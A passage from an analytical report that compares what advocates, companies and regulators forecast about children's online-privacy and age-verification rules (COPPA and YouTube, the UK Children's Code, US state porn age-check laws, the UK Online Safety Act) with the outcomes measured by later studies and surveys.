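The two teams disagree about audiences. Kircher and Foerderer found that children's channels gained subscribers overall, as did the smallest ones, whereas Johnson's team found the heaviest losses among the smallest. The most likely reason is that Kircher and Foerderer left out channels that had closed. The surviving channels may have picked up the closed channels' viewers. Both teams found that creators made fewer children's videos. Kircher has warned that a complete ban on tracking could harm educational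 opportunities (TUM's *When the Cookie Banner Becomes a Source of Inspiration*).

The closest thing to a test of the app developers' 2013 forecast came in 2019. In December 2018 campaigners had complained to the FTC that children's apps in Google's Play Store were breaking COPPA. In May 2019 Google banned targeted ads in all apps aimed at children, starting that September. The head of the game company WildWorks said he didn't know how long his firm could continue without advertising.

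Kircher and Foerderer (2024) compared Android games rated suitable from age 10, which the ban covered, with games rated from 13, which it did not. The two groups have similar players, and only a small fraction of games changed their rating to avoid the ban. To make the groups more alike, they matched 2,917 games from each on traits such as type, popularity, price, age and past updates. They followed these games from June 2018 to March 2020.

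Their main measure was whether a game received new features in a given month. They found these updates by searching developers' release notes for the words "new", "added", "upgrade" and "major". Two assistants classified 100 notes by hand and agreed with the method on 94.

The ban cut a game's chance of getting new features in any month from 4.8 percent to 4.0 percent, a 16.7 percent drop. The drop was about twice as large for games from young firms and from firms that made only children's games. Only the top tenth of games by rating or popularity received more updates than before, perhaps because weaker rivals had given up.

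Developers with both children's games and unaffected games also updated the children's games less often and the others more often. This shift is a loss for children, but it complicates the estimate, because some of the effort may have gone into the comparison games. When Kircher and Foerderer instead used educational games that already met Google's rules as the comparison, the estimated fall in updates was 10.4 percent. With games for Apple devices it was 33.3 percent, so it is much more certain that updates fell than by how much.

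Games covered by the ban were also 10.9 percent more likely to disappear from the store. Developers withdrew some of these games, but Google removed others for breaking the new rules, and the data don't distinguish the two. In a smaller comparison of 198 affected developers with 198 others, the affected developers' chance of releasing a new game in a given month fell by 36.3 percent. In *Ban Targeted Advertising?*, Kircher and Foerderer scale this up to 65,712 missing games a year across 54,038 developers, which is a large extrapolation from a sample of 396.

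Developers did cut back, as developers in 2013 had warned, but they were responding to a stricter rule. Google banned targeted ads even where parents would have consented. This evidence does not show that developers left when the FTC changed its definition in 2013. The losses researchers have measured came in 2019 and 2020, when Google and YouTube began to impose restrictions that many producers had previously escaped. A 2013 forecast that ignored enforcement would have correctly predicted losses, but about six years too early.

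### Mislabelled videos and the Disney settlement

YouTube's system relies on creators to label their videos honestly, even though they lose money by doing so. This was part of the reason Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter voted against the 2019 settlement. According to EPIC, she wanted the order to require a "technological backstop" against targeted ads for children. YouTube built its detection software anyway, but in 2025 the FTC alleged that the software had failed to catch a very large company's videos for years.

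Disney agreed to pay $10 million to settle a COPPA case with the FTC. According to Brandenburg (2025), in *FTC Puts Content Creators On Notice In $10 Million COPPA Settlement*, Disney labeled whole channels rather than individual videos under a policy covering more than 1,250 YouTube channels. A children's video on a channel marked "not made for kids" took that label by default. YouTube then collected data from the video's viewers and showed targeted ads on the video, and Disney ran its own targeted campaigns on such videos. In June 2020 YouTube told Disney that it had corrected the labels on more than 300 videos, but the FTC alleged that Disney kept its policy.

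If the allegations are right, Disney earned money from targeted ads on children's videos while small creators who had labelled theirs correctly did not. Johnson and colleagues sorted videos by these labels and name Disney as an example of a mixed channel, so some of the apparent move away from children's videos at such channels may have been mislabelling.

Under the settlement, Disney must review whether each video it posts to YouTube is for children. It can stop if YouTube adopts age assurance that establishes the age or age range of all its users, or if YouTube no longer lets creators label videos as made for children. The FTC said it hoped to encourage age assurance. If YouTube knew viewers' ages, it could restore personalised ads for adults who watch children's videos, and creators could recover some of their lost income, but everyone who uses the site would have to go through an age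 check.

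## Records of product changes: the UK Age Appropriate Design Code

Unlike the YouTube settlement, the UK code left few unaffected companies for comparison, because it covers nearly every service that under-18s are likely to use. The evidence on outcomes is mostly lists of changes at large platforms and surveys of companies, parents and children. The forecasts are also harder to judge than usual, because the ICO rewrote the code after hearing them and the most alarming ones describe rules that never took effect.

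### Forecasts about the 2019 draft

The ICO published a draft of the code in April 2019 and received more than 450 written responses, according to its *Consultation on Age appropriate design* (2020). The draft, *Age-appropriate design code* (2019), would have required a service to apply the standards to all its users unless it had "robust age-verification mechanisms" to tell adults from children. The standards would have turned off by default the profiling that websites use to sell targeted ads.

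DMG Media, which publishes the Daily Mail, MailOnline and Metro.co.uk, forecast "the collapse of the online news industry" in *Age appropriate design*, its response to the consultation. MailOnline and Metro.co.uk were free to read and earned all their money from ads. When readers refused cookies, the company sold ads matched to the page instead, which brought in only 15 percent as much. If it had to treat every reader as a child until proven otherwise, it would have to give up 85 percent of its ad revenue or ask readers for a passport or driving licence. It expected readers to refuse and go to the BBC. Its forecast included the loss of almost 500 of its own jobs in the UK and nearly 350 abroad.

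The News Media Association (2019), which represents publishers, also said that "audience and advertising would disappear". Press Gazette's *Exclude media from draft child data safeguards or undermine news industry* reported that the Society of Editors thought some regional titles might have to close.

The Internet Association, a trade group for more than 40 large internet companies, made a wider set of predictions. It said websites would collect far more personal data, including photo identity documents, from both adults and children. Some would bar under-18s, as some American news sites had blocked European readers after the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect. It also predicted that companies would invest in other countries and that the costs would fall hardest on start-ups. The group worried that switching off location tracking by default might affect whether children got home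 safely.

Supporters were less specific. According to the government's *Explanatory memorandum to the Age Appropriate Design Code 2020* (DCMS, 2020), child development experts, children's groups and parents praised the draft in the consultation and wanted the ICO to implement it quickly and in full.

### What the ICO changed

The final version, published in January 2020, let services match the certainty of an age check to the risk that their use of data posed to children, so a low-risk service could simply ask users their age. The ICO told Press Gazette that a tick box or a typed date of birth would probably be enough for news sites that followed an editorial code, as Tobitt (2020) reported in *News websites will have to ask readers to declare age*. Guidance for publishers confirmed that they could still sell targeted ads to readers who consented. The ICO also gave companies a year to prepare.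 The Internet Association had objected to a plan to give them 21 days.

Trade groups claimed credit for changes to the draft code. According to the law firm Wiggin, the News Media Association said that "vital changes" had followed its negotiations. The advertisers' body ISBA made a similar claim in *ICO publish age appropriate design code*. The ICO acknowledged that it had dropped the draft's more rigid approach to age in response to comments.

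DMG Media's forecast depended on a rule that the ICO abandoned, so it could not be tested. MailOnline did not close when the code took full effect, but that does not show what the draft would have done. The ICO's rewrite of the draft does not prove that the company was right either. A publisher seeking an exemption has a strong incentive to describe the worst case, and nobody tested the company's guess that readers would refuse to prove their age.

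By the company's own figures, about 5.3 percent of its users were under 18. If it lost 85 percent of its ad revenue from those users alone, and they were worth as much to advertisers as adults, its total ad revenue would fall by 4.5 percent (0.053 × 0.85). The real loss would probably be smaller, because a 15-year-old can tick the box for adults or agree to cookies.

Critics' forecasts about the final text still count. Open Rights Group's *Data Regulator pushes ahead with age gates* credited the ICO with useful changes but warned that age checks "could become a barrier to adults reaching legal content". Ian Murray of the Society of Editors thought that even a tick box might put readers off, especially children.

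### The regulator's own forecast

One critic of the draft, Burns (2019), in *Just how bad is the ICO's draft Age Appropriate Design Code*, complained that the ICO had not estimated what it would cost. An estimate appeared in July 2020, more than seven months after the ICO had submitted the finished code to the government. This impact assessment, the ICO's *Age Appropriate Design Code* (2020), put the total at £60 million, but that covers only the time needed to read the code:

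- The code has 34,402 words, which at 75 words a minute takes 7.64 hours.
- A manager's time costs £26.91 an hour, so reading it costs £206.
- About 290,000 businesses fall within its scope, and 290,000 × £206 is about £60 million.

The ICO did not count the two costs that worried companies most, lost revenue from targeted ads and the expense of building separate versions for different ages. It attributed the first to existing privacy law and the second to Parliament's instructions. This is reasonable for measuring what the ICO's own drafting added, but a company that had been ignoring the privacy law would still lose ad revenue when it began to comply. Some companies had said this loss could make their services unviable. The ICO replied that it had no evidence from which to estimate this, and suggested it might look into lost revenue at its 2022 review.

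The ICO forecast that 14.2 million children would benefit from higher privacy standards and lower online risk, and that up to 15.6 million parents would gain confidence. These are the total numbers of children and parents in the UK. Its assessment does not include an estimate of how much any of them would gain.

### What companies and families told the ICO

The ICO's *Children's code evaluation* (2023) came from a team inside the regulator that had not worked on the code. Its main evidence on companies was a survey that IFF Research ran three times between early 2021 and late 2022. The survey has no baseline because all three rounds took place after the code had come into force.

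| Companies' answers | Early 2021 | Late 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Had incurred costs related to the code | 41% | 29% |
| Most common amount, among those with costs | £5,001 to £20,000 | £1,000 or less |
| Had recently made changes to conform | 37% | 27% |
| Believed they already conformed fully or to a large extent | 73% | 78% |

Complying cost money, and in the last round 85 percent of the companies with costs attributed them wholly or mostly to the code. The middle of the early range is £12,500. If just 4,800 companies, under 2 percent of the 290,000, spent that much, the total would reach the ICO's £60 million, so reading the code was probably a small part of the actual cost.

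The ICO attributed the later fall in costs to companies having done most of the work early, which is plausible, but some had done very little. The survey showed companies that knew of the code seven statements about it, and fewer than 1 percent correctly picked out the two true ones. Interviewees said that the lack of heavy penalties had removed the urgency, and many small firms had not found time to learn the rules. The forecast that small firms would struggle most was partly correct, though many of them coped by putting the work off.

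News publishers seem to have coped easily. By the end of 2022, the ICO's guidance page for them had received 241 views, about two a week. The ICO suspected low awareness in the industry, but the News Media Association had helped write the guidance and may have passed it on to publishers. Either way, the final code does not seem to have threatened the industry's survival.

The ICO had also predicted that child-friendly design would become a selling point. In early 2021, 11 percent of 208 companies named higher revenue or profit as an opportunity from the code. In late 2022, 1 of 100 companies did, although more mentioned marketing than in 2021.

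Separate surveys of families in 2021 and 2022 show little sign of the confidence that parents were predicted to gain. The share of parents who had heard of the code fell from 29 to 20 percent, and the share of children who thought it would make them more comfortable online fell from 34 to 20 percent. This is weak evidence against the forecast, because parents could still benefit from a safer app without knowing why it was safer.

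The surveys also found that 39 percent of children had given a false age to get into a website, and that half of parents had helped a child get round an age limit. There was no survey from before the code, so it is unclear whether the code changed either figure. False ages weaken the code's protections, as they weakened COPPA's.

### Counts of changes at the large platforms

Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced 128 changes to children's privacy and safety between 2017 and 2024, according to Digital Futures for Children's *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (2024). Digital Futures for Children is a joint project of the London School of Economics and the 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights group that campaigns for stricter enforcement of the code. The researchers logged public announcements and asked 50 companies for information, but only eight answered, according to the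 5Rights Foundation's summary.

The number of recorded changes peaked at 42 in 2021, the year companies had to comply fully with the code, and averaged about 12 in the other years. For example, around that time TikTok made the accounts of under-16s private, Facebook and Instagram limited advertisers to targeting under-18s by age and location, and YouTube turned off autoplay for 13- to 17-year-olds.

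In a second count, the US group Children and Screens found 91 changes on six platforms and attributed all of them to the code. Its review, *UK Age Appropriate Design Code Assessment* (2024), went to legislators in Vermont. The two totals are not comparable because they cover different companies and periods. Both counts also treat a new reminder to take a break the same as a ban on targeted ads, and both rely on what companies chose to announce.

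As the code's supporters predicted, the biggest platforms adopted safer default settings. In 2024 the ICO reviewed social media and video-sharing services and found that most made children's profiles private by default (*Children's Code Strategy progress update*, 2024). It is harder to say how much of this the code caused.

The timing suggests that the code influenced product changes. Google announced its package on 10 August 2021, about three weeks before the year of preparation ended, although the ICO's evaluation lists it among changes made after the year ended. But companies were also under other pressure to make such changes. The ICO's evaluation mentions enforcement by other European regulators and the publicity around Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who testified to the US Senate in October 2021. Her testimony came too late to explain Google's August announcement. The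 Digital Futures for Children report covers the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's later Online Safety Act as well as the code, and it counts changes that companies made in anticipation of a law. The ICO concluded that it was "impossible to know" how much of the change to attribute to the code.

Companies applied many of the changes worldwide, which removed the best comparison for judging the code's effects. If TikTok had made accounts private only in the UK, the code would be the obvious explanation, and researchers could have compared British teenagers with French ones. A worldwide change is good for French teenagers too, and the ICO reasonably counts it as a success, but it leaves researchers no unaffected country to compare with the UK. California's decision to copy the code spread its influence further and made the comparison harder still.

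A list of product changes does not show that children were better off. To show that, we would need to know how many children kept the new settings, how many never received them because they had registered with false ages, and whether those who did receive them had fewer bad experiences. Three years into enforcement, ICO research with children found that sharing their live location was still normal for many of them, according to 5Rights Foundation's *ICO research illustrates risk to children's data*. *Regulation is working. That might be the problem* suggests that platforms may be learning to satisfy regulators while the risks to children remain.

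The ICO reported in its *Children's code strategy interim impact review* (2025) that eight platforms had improved their data protection after it intervened, affecting at least 747,000 children aged 3 to 17, or 6 percent of the age group. This minimum leaves out changes that companies made without prompting, so it does not contradict the forecast of 14.2 million. It is a count of children whose services changed and does not measure whether they became safer.

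### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The code led to few penalties in its first few years. At the time of the 2023 evaluation, the ICO had assessed more than 50 organisations, audited 10 services and had 11 investigations open, according to its *Children's code research*. Its £12.7 million fine on TikTok that year concerned the data of under-13s who used the app in 2020, before companies had to meet the code. TikTok dropped its appeal and agreed to pay in September 2026, as reported in The News International's *TikTok drops appeal, agrees to pay £12.7m child data fine* (2026).

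5Rights Foundation's *Regulation is making digital spaces safer for children* reports that a follow-up by Digital Futures for Children examined 70 platforms between 2024 and 2026 and found that weak enforcement had encouraged poor practice by the large companies. By then the ICO had become tougher. In February 2026 it fined MediaLab, the owner of the image-sharing site Imgur, £247,590, according to SCL's *ICO fines Reddit £14.47 million for children's privacy failures*. Later that month it fined Reddit £14.47 million. Reddit's terms barred under-13s, but it had no robust way of checking users' ages and had not formally assessed the risks to children before January 2025. Reddit appealed, then withdrew its appeal in December 2026 while still disagreeing with the decision, according to *Reddit agrees to nearly $19 million fine* (Smalley, 2026). Both fines were for breaches of data protection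 law, not of the code itself.

The Reddit case revives the Internet Association's 2019 forecast that the code would make services collect more private information about their users. The forecast had looked wrong since 2020, when the ICO calmed its critics by accepting that some services could rely on the age a user typed in. The ICO now regards a typed-in age as insufficient where children face risk, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK ICO fines online platform £14.47m* (2026). Reddit complained that this reading of the law would make it collect more private information about its users, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Reddit to appeal UK fine of £14.5m*.

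The prediction has not come true for the web as a whole, and news sites that follow an editorial code still have the ICO's assurance from 2020. It is starting to come true for social platforms, but the Online Safety Act also requires age checks on some services, so it is hard to say which law is responsible. Nobody can measure the change since 2019 precisely either, because in 2024 the ICO was still commissioning research to establish how many services checked ages (ICO, 2024).

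### Forecasts with no outcome data

No one appears to have studied prices, revenue or the supply of services under the UK code as Johnson and colleagues studied YouTube. Several predictions on both sides therefore remain untested:

- **Lost advertising revenue.** The chapter of the ICO's evaluation on companies covers their costs and opportunities, but gives no figure for lost revenue.
- **Services leaving the UK.** Imgur withdrew in 2025, but one site can't show how common exit was. A company that had left would not have answered the ICO's survey, which is the same blind spot as in the FTC's review of COPPA.
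- **Investment and start-ups going abroad.** Britain left the EU's single market during the code's first months, in the middle of a pandemic, so a fall in investment would have had several possible causes.
- **Services barring under-18s, or children losing useful features.** There is no count of either. The ICO's surveys found that 59 percent of LGBTQ+ children had given a false age to use a website, compared with 39 percent of all children. Its evaluation warned that broad age limits could push these children towards worse services, but did not measure whether this had happened.
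- **Less harm to children.** The ICO expected fewer emotional and physical harms and, eventually, savings for public services. In 2023 it said that it could not yet measure these wider benefits or attribute them to the code.

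## Browsing and search data: age checks on adult sites

Researchers studying age checks on pornography sites can compare states with and without the law, and they have records of what people did online. They had neither for the UK code. Nearly all the American records are of adults, however. The best direct evidence on children comes from the UK, where a different law, the Online Safety Act, has required pornography sites to check ages since July 2025.

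### What each side predicted

Supporters of the state laws expected children to lose easy access to pornography and to be better off for it. Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, note that research on harm to minors is mostly correlational, because experiments that show pornography to children would be unethical. It is easier to check whether children lost access than whether they benefited.

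Some legislators seem not to have expected the laws to affect adults. Louise Lucas, a Virginia state senator, voted for her state's law to protect children. In June 2023, just after Pornhub blocked the whole state, she asked on X whether "anyone else's Pornhub" wasn't working (The 19th, 2024).

Critics predicted that users would evade age checks or move to other sites. In 2024, a spokeswoman for ExpressVPN told reporters that people "still find a way" to reach pornography when legislators restrict it, according to Popular Science's *Online porn restrictions are leading to a VPN boom*. When Florida's law took effect in January 2025, Pornhub's owner, Aylo, predicted that users would turn to sites that ignored the law, or evade it in other ways, unless states enforced it properly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, published the statement. Aylo's traffic in Louisiana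 had already fallen by about 80 percent, and the company said that these people had not stopped looking for pornography but had "migrated to darker corners of the internet".

The Free Speech Coalition, the American pornography industry's trade group, went further in *The Real Effect of State Age Verification Laws*, which concluded that the laws had made no meaningful difference to minors' access. Aylo, the trade group and the VPN companies all had money at stake, and by then they had seen the first results from Louisiana.

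### How the sites responded

Pornhub remains open in only two of the states with age-check laws: Louisiana, where an outside company checks visitors' ages, and Ohio, where Pornhub's owner, Aylo, argues that the law as written does not apply to it. In the other states, Aylo usually blocked the site within a few days of the law taking effect. In Texas, however, an appeals court let the state enforce its law in November 2023, and Pornhub stayed open until March 2024, a little over two weeks after the state's attorney general sued. Texans who visited the site then saw a notice in which Aylo blamed their elected officials, according to Reason, a libertarian magazine.

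The two big competitors that kept operating without age checks, XVideos and XNXX, share a Czech owner, and it was unclear whether a state could successfully sue a foreign company. But Pornhub's owner, Aylo, is Canadian, so foreign ownership can't fully explain the difference. Brown and colleagues suspect that Aylo was more cautious because Pornhub is the best-known site and had already faced a scandal over videos of child abuse.

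Researchers at Georgia Tech looked for age checks on a much larger set of websites by visiting them automatically from different states. They found software from age-check companies on more than 1,500 sites in both Texas and Georgia, and on more than 500 in New York, which had no age-check law. Compliance was still low among sites that described themselves as mainly for adults.

### Following half a million devices

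Brown and colleagues used records from Comscore, a company that measures internet audiences. Comscore gives volunteers rewards, such as free software, for installing a program that logs the sites they visit. The data cover about 550,000 computers and phones from January 2022 to December 2024.

Google and most other companies use the internet connection to work out a user's location, so a Texan on a VPN may appear to be in Sweden. Comscore uses the location in the volunteer's household details, which a VPN does not change, so any visits the Texan makes to Pornhub still appear in the Texas data.

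The researchers compared devices in each state with devices in states where Pornhub was still open, from 16 weeks before the block to 8 weeks after it. The results include only 15 of the 25 states because the other 10 states' laws came too late. The table shows what happened in the second month after a block to the time people had previously spent on the 25 largest adult sites.

| What happened to the time | Minutes per device per week | Of every 100 hours | Share of the 50 restricted hours | Forecast it supports |
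|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was already on sites that never complied | 2.29 | about 50 | – | Aylo's warning about poor enforcement |
| Continued on complying sites (evasion) | 1.41 | about 30 | 60% | Critics' forecast of mass VPN use |
| Moved to sites that did not comply (displacement) | 0.49 | about 10 | 20% | Critics' forecast of a move to other sites |
| Stopped | 0.49 | about 10 | 20% | Supporters' forecast of less access, but for adults |

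The forecast of mass VPN use did best. People kept up more than half of the viewing that the restrictions should have ended.

Viewers also moved to other sites, but not to "darker corners". Nearly all the viewing time that moved went to XVideos, where viewing rose by about a third, and XNXX, where it rose by about a fifth. Brown and colleagues also had data on visits to more than 200,000 other adult sites, and found no measurable shift to those outside the top 25. Aylo may consider XVideos a darker corner, although it was already one of the most popular sites in the country.

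About a fifth of the restricted viewing ended, so Aylo was also wrong that nobody stopped. Supporters can cite that reduction, which was a tenth of total viewing. The 80 percent fall in Aylo's Louisiana traffic doesn't show how many people stopped, because residents who switched on a VPN would also disappear from its count for the state.

Aylo and the Free Speech Coalition want phones and computers to check their owner's age once and pass the result to every site. Brown and colleagues point out that this could reduce evasion through VPNs but would not stop people from using sites that ignore the law. In their data, those sites accounted for about 60 of the 100 hours after the blocks took effect.

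### How firm are the 30 hours?

The estimate of evasion is less certain than the estimate of how much viewing stopped. Brown and colleagues could not see whether anyone was using a VPN, so they counted any time people still spent on complying sites as evasion. Some of that viewing was lawful, because adults in Louisiana could still verify their age on Pornhub, and some other sites checked ages instead of blocking everyone.

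The researchers' figures also imply that viewing time fell by a larger share on Pornhub than on the other complying sites. Pornhub kept 0.64 of its 1.40 minutes a week, or 46 percent, while the others kept about 0.77 of their 0.99 minutes, or 78 percent. The more likely explanation is that some of the smaller sites had not yet restricted access, since it is hard to see why people would use a VPN so much more readily for them than for Pornhub. Brown and colleagues classified sites partly from news reports and partly by checking which were accessible in May 2026, more than a year after their browsing data end.

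If Pornhub's 46 percent is closer to the true rate, users kept about 23 of the 50 restricted hours through evasion instead of 30. Evasion would still be the most common response.

The effect did not wear off during the study. Total time on adult sites fell by 0.21 minutes a week in the first month after a block and by 0.50 minutes in the second, or about 8 percent. People may have resumed viewing later as they learned about VPNs, but the comparison stops after eight weeks.

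The sample has other limits. It excludes private browsing, which many people use for pornography, and people who browse privately may be more willing to use a VPN. Computers made up 87 percent of the devices, whereas Pornhub says 92 percent of its American visits come from mobile devices. The data also end before the Supreme Court upheld the Texas law in 2025, and before Florida sued XVideos and XNXX for ignoring the state's law. If such lawsuits succeed, the 50 hours on sites that never complied could shrink.

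### Search and traffic studies

Several other researchers have used Google Trends, which reports a search term's popularity on a scale from 0 to 100. The latest version of *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) compares each state that passed a law with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of states without one. If a mix of, say, 60 percent Ohio and 40 percent Iowa closely tracked a state's searches before its law, searches in that mix afterward serve as an estimate of what would have happened without the law. The researchers published their plan in advance and repeated the analysis with many choices of method to check that the result didn't depend on any one of them.

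George Ford, chief economist of the Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank, studied a longer period in *Unintended Consequences of Age Verification Laws* (2025). He tracked searches for "VPN" and "free porn" for 36 weeks after each block.

| Study | Complying sites | Other sites | VPNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, minutes of use in the second month | Pornhub down 54% | XVideos up 33%, XNXX up 20% | At most about 30 of every 100 hours |
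| Lang and colleagues, searches after three months | Largest site down 51% | Largest non-complying site up 48.1% | Searches up 23.6% |
| Ford, searches over 36 weeks | Not measured | "Free porn" up about 30%, then steady at about 25% | Searches up about 47% at first, fading after about 20 weeks |

The estimates for Pornhub are close, even though one is based on minutes of viewing and the other on searches. The two VPN search figures are also consistent, because Lang and colleagues measured at three months, when the surge Ford found was already fading.

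Search data can't show how total viewing changed. Google Trends doesn't give the number of searches for each site. If Pornhub had 100 searches a day and XVideos 40, a 51 percent fall for Pornhub and a 48 percent rise for XVideos would mean 51 fewer searches for Pornhub and only about 19 more for XVideos. Lang and colleagues acknowledged, in a passage that Reason quoted, that they could not tell how far the changes in searches translated into visits, but they found that searches for the major sites had closely followed traffic estimates since 2020.

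Searches for VPNs are a worse measure of VPN use, because a person may search once and then use the software for years. Many adults already had a VPN and did not need to search. Lang and colleagues cite a survey in which 46 percent of American adults used one.

Ford warned that people who search for "free porn" may end up on sites with worse content and weaker moderation. The increase in searches lasted, but browsing records show no shift to such sites in the first two months. A slower shift is possible, but nobody has followed individual users for long enough to find out.

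Brown and colleagues describe two more studies with similar findings. Spencer (2025) also used Google searches and found less interest in complying sites and more in their rivals. Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used estimates of website traffic in five states with laws and ten without, and also found people moving to sites that ignored the laws, along with a fall in total visits to 24 popular sites. Because traffic estimates by state miss people using VPNs, some of that fall may be evasion.

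### The VPN companies' surges

VPN companies published far larger numbers. The Free Speech Coalition lists increases of 1,150 percent in Florida, 874 percent in Utah, 542 percent in Alabama, 482 percent in Montana and 275 percent in Texas. It presents these as increases in VPN use, but the accompanying text refers to searches, and the group's *Appendix*, which gives sources for its claims, describes an increase in interest in VPNs.

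Popular Science also gives the 275 percent figure for Texas, describing it as the rise in demand on a single day, 15 March 2024, as estimated by the VPN review site Top10VPN. Such peaks can be short. According to a CNN analysis of Google searches, carried by the local station KRDO, Texans' searches for VPNs quadrupled within hours of Pornhub's announcement and had begun to fall by early the next morning.

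A one-day surge in VPN searches is weak evidence of lasting use. Suppose Floridians normally made 1,000 searches for VPNs a day. A rise of 1,150 percent would take that to 12,500. If searches returned to normal the next day, the total for the year would rise from 365,000 to 376,500, or about 3 percent. Real surges fade more slowly, but the 23.6 percent increase after three months is a much better guide to lasting use than the 1,150 percent figure.

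The companies were nevertheless right that many people would use VPNs. Their figures were poor evidence for this, but the browsing data are better evidence and also support it.

### What the American data suggest about minors

Comscore does not track children's devices, so Brown and colleagues looked for indirect signs of how the laws affected children. Viewing fell less among adults aged 18 to 24 than among those aged 25 to 44, apparently because the younger group used VPNs more. If teenagers behave like young adults, the laws affected them less than they affected most people. But viewing fell more on computers in households with children than on those in other households, which could mean that children using the family computer cut back more. Because these signs conflict, Brown and colleagues rightly call the evidence inconclusive.

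Children also see pornography on services that the laws do not cover. In a survey that Brown and colleagues cite, 44 percent of American teenagers aged 13 to 17 had deliberately watched pornography. Of these, 44 percent watched it weekly on pornography sites and 38 percent on social media. Even a law that kept every minor off pornography sites would not restrict what they see on social media.

Ford tried to work out how much the laws would have to protect minors to justify the cost to adults. He assumed that 30 percent of 13- to 17-year-olds and 75 percent of adults aged 18 to 64 watch pornography. Given the size of the two age groups, that makes about 25 adult viewers for every teenage viewer:

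(0.656 × 0.75) ÷ (0.066 × 0.30) ≈ 25

If a law deterred the same share of teenagers and adults, it would pass Ford's test only if the average harm it spared a teenager was 25 times the average benefit an adult lost. Ford lowered this to 20 times by assuming that the laws deter minors 1.25 times as often as adults. He seems to have got the 1.25 by dividing young people's rate of VPN use, 40 percent, by the adult rate, 32 percent. But the law fails to deter people with VPNs. Using the shares without VPNs gives 0.60 ÷ 0.68, or about 0.88, which raises the requirement to about 28 times.

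Neither number is very reliable, because nobody has measured what share of minors the state laws deterred. But they show why the question matters to people who judge these laws mainly by their effect on adults.

### The UK's age checks

The UK's Online Safety Act comes closer than the state laws to meeting Aylo's condition of proper enforcement. It applies nationwide, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine sites that display pornography without effective age checks. A tick box or a typed-in birth date is not enough. According to Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites, including the ten largest, had checks by June 2026, up from 41 in August 2025, and another ten blocked British visitors. XVideos and XNXX, which ignored the American state laws, check ages in the UK.

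By July 2026 Ofcom had investigated the providers of 88 adult services, and 73 percent of those services had since introduced age checks or blocked access from the UK. Ofcom had fined seven providers, and the largest fine was £1.35 million.

Many adults completed the checks. Ofcom collected figures from 32 pornography, social media and dating services, which carried out over 69 million checks between July and December 2025, up from 3 million in the previous six months. Some users may have been checked more than once. The Free Speech Coalition had claimed that 97 percent of visitors refuse to prove their age. According to TechRadar's *The age verification effect*, Aylo told the BBC that Pornhub's UK visits had fallen by 77 percent, close to the fall it had reported in Louisiana. Nearly a quarter of visits remained, though some of these may have ended at the age check.

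Other measures show smaller falls. The Independent reported a 31 percent drop in Pornhub's unique visitors in one month. According to PC Pro's *The VPN hunt is on* (2026), Ofcom found that visits to pornography sites overall fell by a third in the first three months. None of these figures includes a comparison country, and they can leave out visits made through VPNs.

Critics quickly said that users had moved to worse sites. Techdirt, a technology blog, called traffic estimates for 90 large sites "hard evidence" that such laws drive users to unregulated ones. Ofcom later tracked 58 sites and found that average traffic fell sharply at those with checks and stayed roughly level at the 17 without them. Ten of these 17 gained visitors, and one went from nearly 10,000 a day to around 25,000, but the largest percentage gains were at sites that had been very small. The lost visitors did not move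 to these 17 sites in large numbers. They may have used VPNs, gone to some of the thousands of other sites, or stopped visiting adult sites.

Displacement may be growing. Since January 2026, the number of top 100 sites that check ages has fallen steadily because sites without checks have become more popular. Americans who left Pornhub could go to XVideos, but in the UK the ten largest sites all check ages, so anyone determined to avoid a check has to use a VPN or a smaller site. Aylo had suggested that proper enforcement would prevent a move to worse sites, but enforcement against only the big sites could encourage one.

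Demand for VPNs jumped, as it had in the United States. TechRadar reported that sign-ups to Proton VPN rose by 1,400 percent when the checks began. Ofcom said that VPN use had since fallen from its July level.

### Children's browsing in the UK

Ofcom also has the only direct record of what children did. Its *Children's Passive Online Measurement Pornography services* (2026) tracked the phones, tablets and computers of 701 children aged 8 to 14 for 28 days each, between October 2025 and March 2026. Of these children, 54 (8 percent) opened a pornography site at least once. About half of those 54, or 4 percent of all the children tracked, opened at least one site without age checks and so probably saw pornography. The rest opened only sites with age checks.

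About 65 percent of visits lasted less than ten seconds, and many children moved quickly from site to site, which suggests that they were looking for one that would let them in. One child followed a different pattern, making 1,441 visits to sites that showed drawn or animated pornography and did not check ages. Ofcom left this child out of its averages because the child accounted for more than half of the group's total time on pornography sites.

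Ofcom had also tracked children when Pornhub had no checks, but it changed its methods between the two rounds, so these figures can't show how much the checks reduced children's access. Only five children visited pornography sites in both rounds. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8, but four of the five opened more sites than before. One 14-year-old boy had used only Pornhub in the earlier round, for 26 minutes. In the later round he spent an hour on 25 sites, including 25 minutes on one without checks. Pornhub's check seems to have worked, but he seems to have got round the law by using other sites.

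Search engines helped children find unchecked sites. Of the children who opened a pornography site, 62 percent went there straight from a search engine at least once. In May 2026 Ofcom searched Google for general pornographic terms without logging in, and a third of the first-page results led to sites with no age check and no block on UK visitors. The Act does not require search engines to check ages, although they must minimise children's exposure to pornography.

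Children's use of VPNs seems lower than critics feared. In a March 2026 survey, 25 percent of 11- to 17-year-olds said they had used a VPN in the past six months, but only 5 percent said they had done so to reach content or features meant for older people. Some children probably did not admit it. The 5 percent is a share of all children, including those not looking for anything restricted, so it isn't comparable with the share of adult viewing that continued through VPNs in the United States. The tracking study can't settle the matter, because switching on a VPN on an iPhone turned off Ofcom's tracker.

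Teenagers aged 15 to 17 are probably the minors most likely to want pornography and best able to get around age checks, but they were too old for the tracking study. Ofcom's nearest evidence on them concerns dating apps, some of which also had to introduce age checks. Among 15- to 17-year-olds online, 12 percent used at least one of the three most popular dating apps in May 2025, before the checks, and 12 percent did in December. The December sample had only 118 teenagers, so it could have missed a moderate fall, but those who used the apps spent an average of at least an hour on each over the month. Two of the four dating services Ofcom examined did not use technology to tell a live face from a photograph.

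## Repeated surveys in Australia: did the age limit keep under-16s off?

Australia's age limit covers services that most older children already used, so researchers could ask children whether they still had accounts. Two teams surveyed the same children before and after the limit began on 10 December 2025. A third published a forecast in April 2026 and checked it in June. Most of their results suggest that the limit closed some accounts but that most under-16s who used social media kept using it.

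### What people forecast about access

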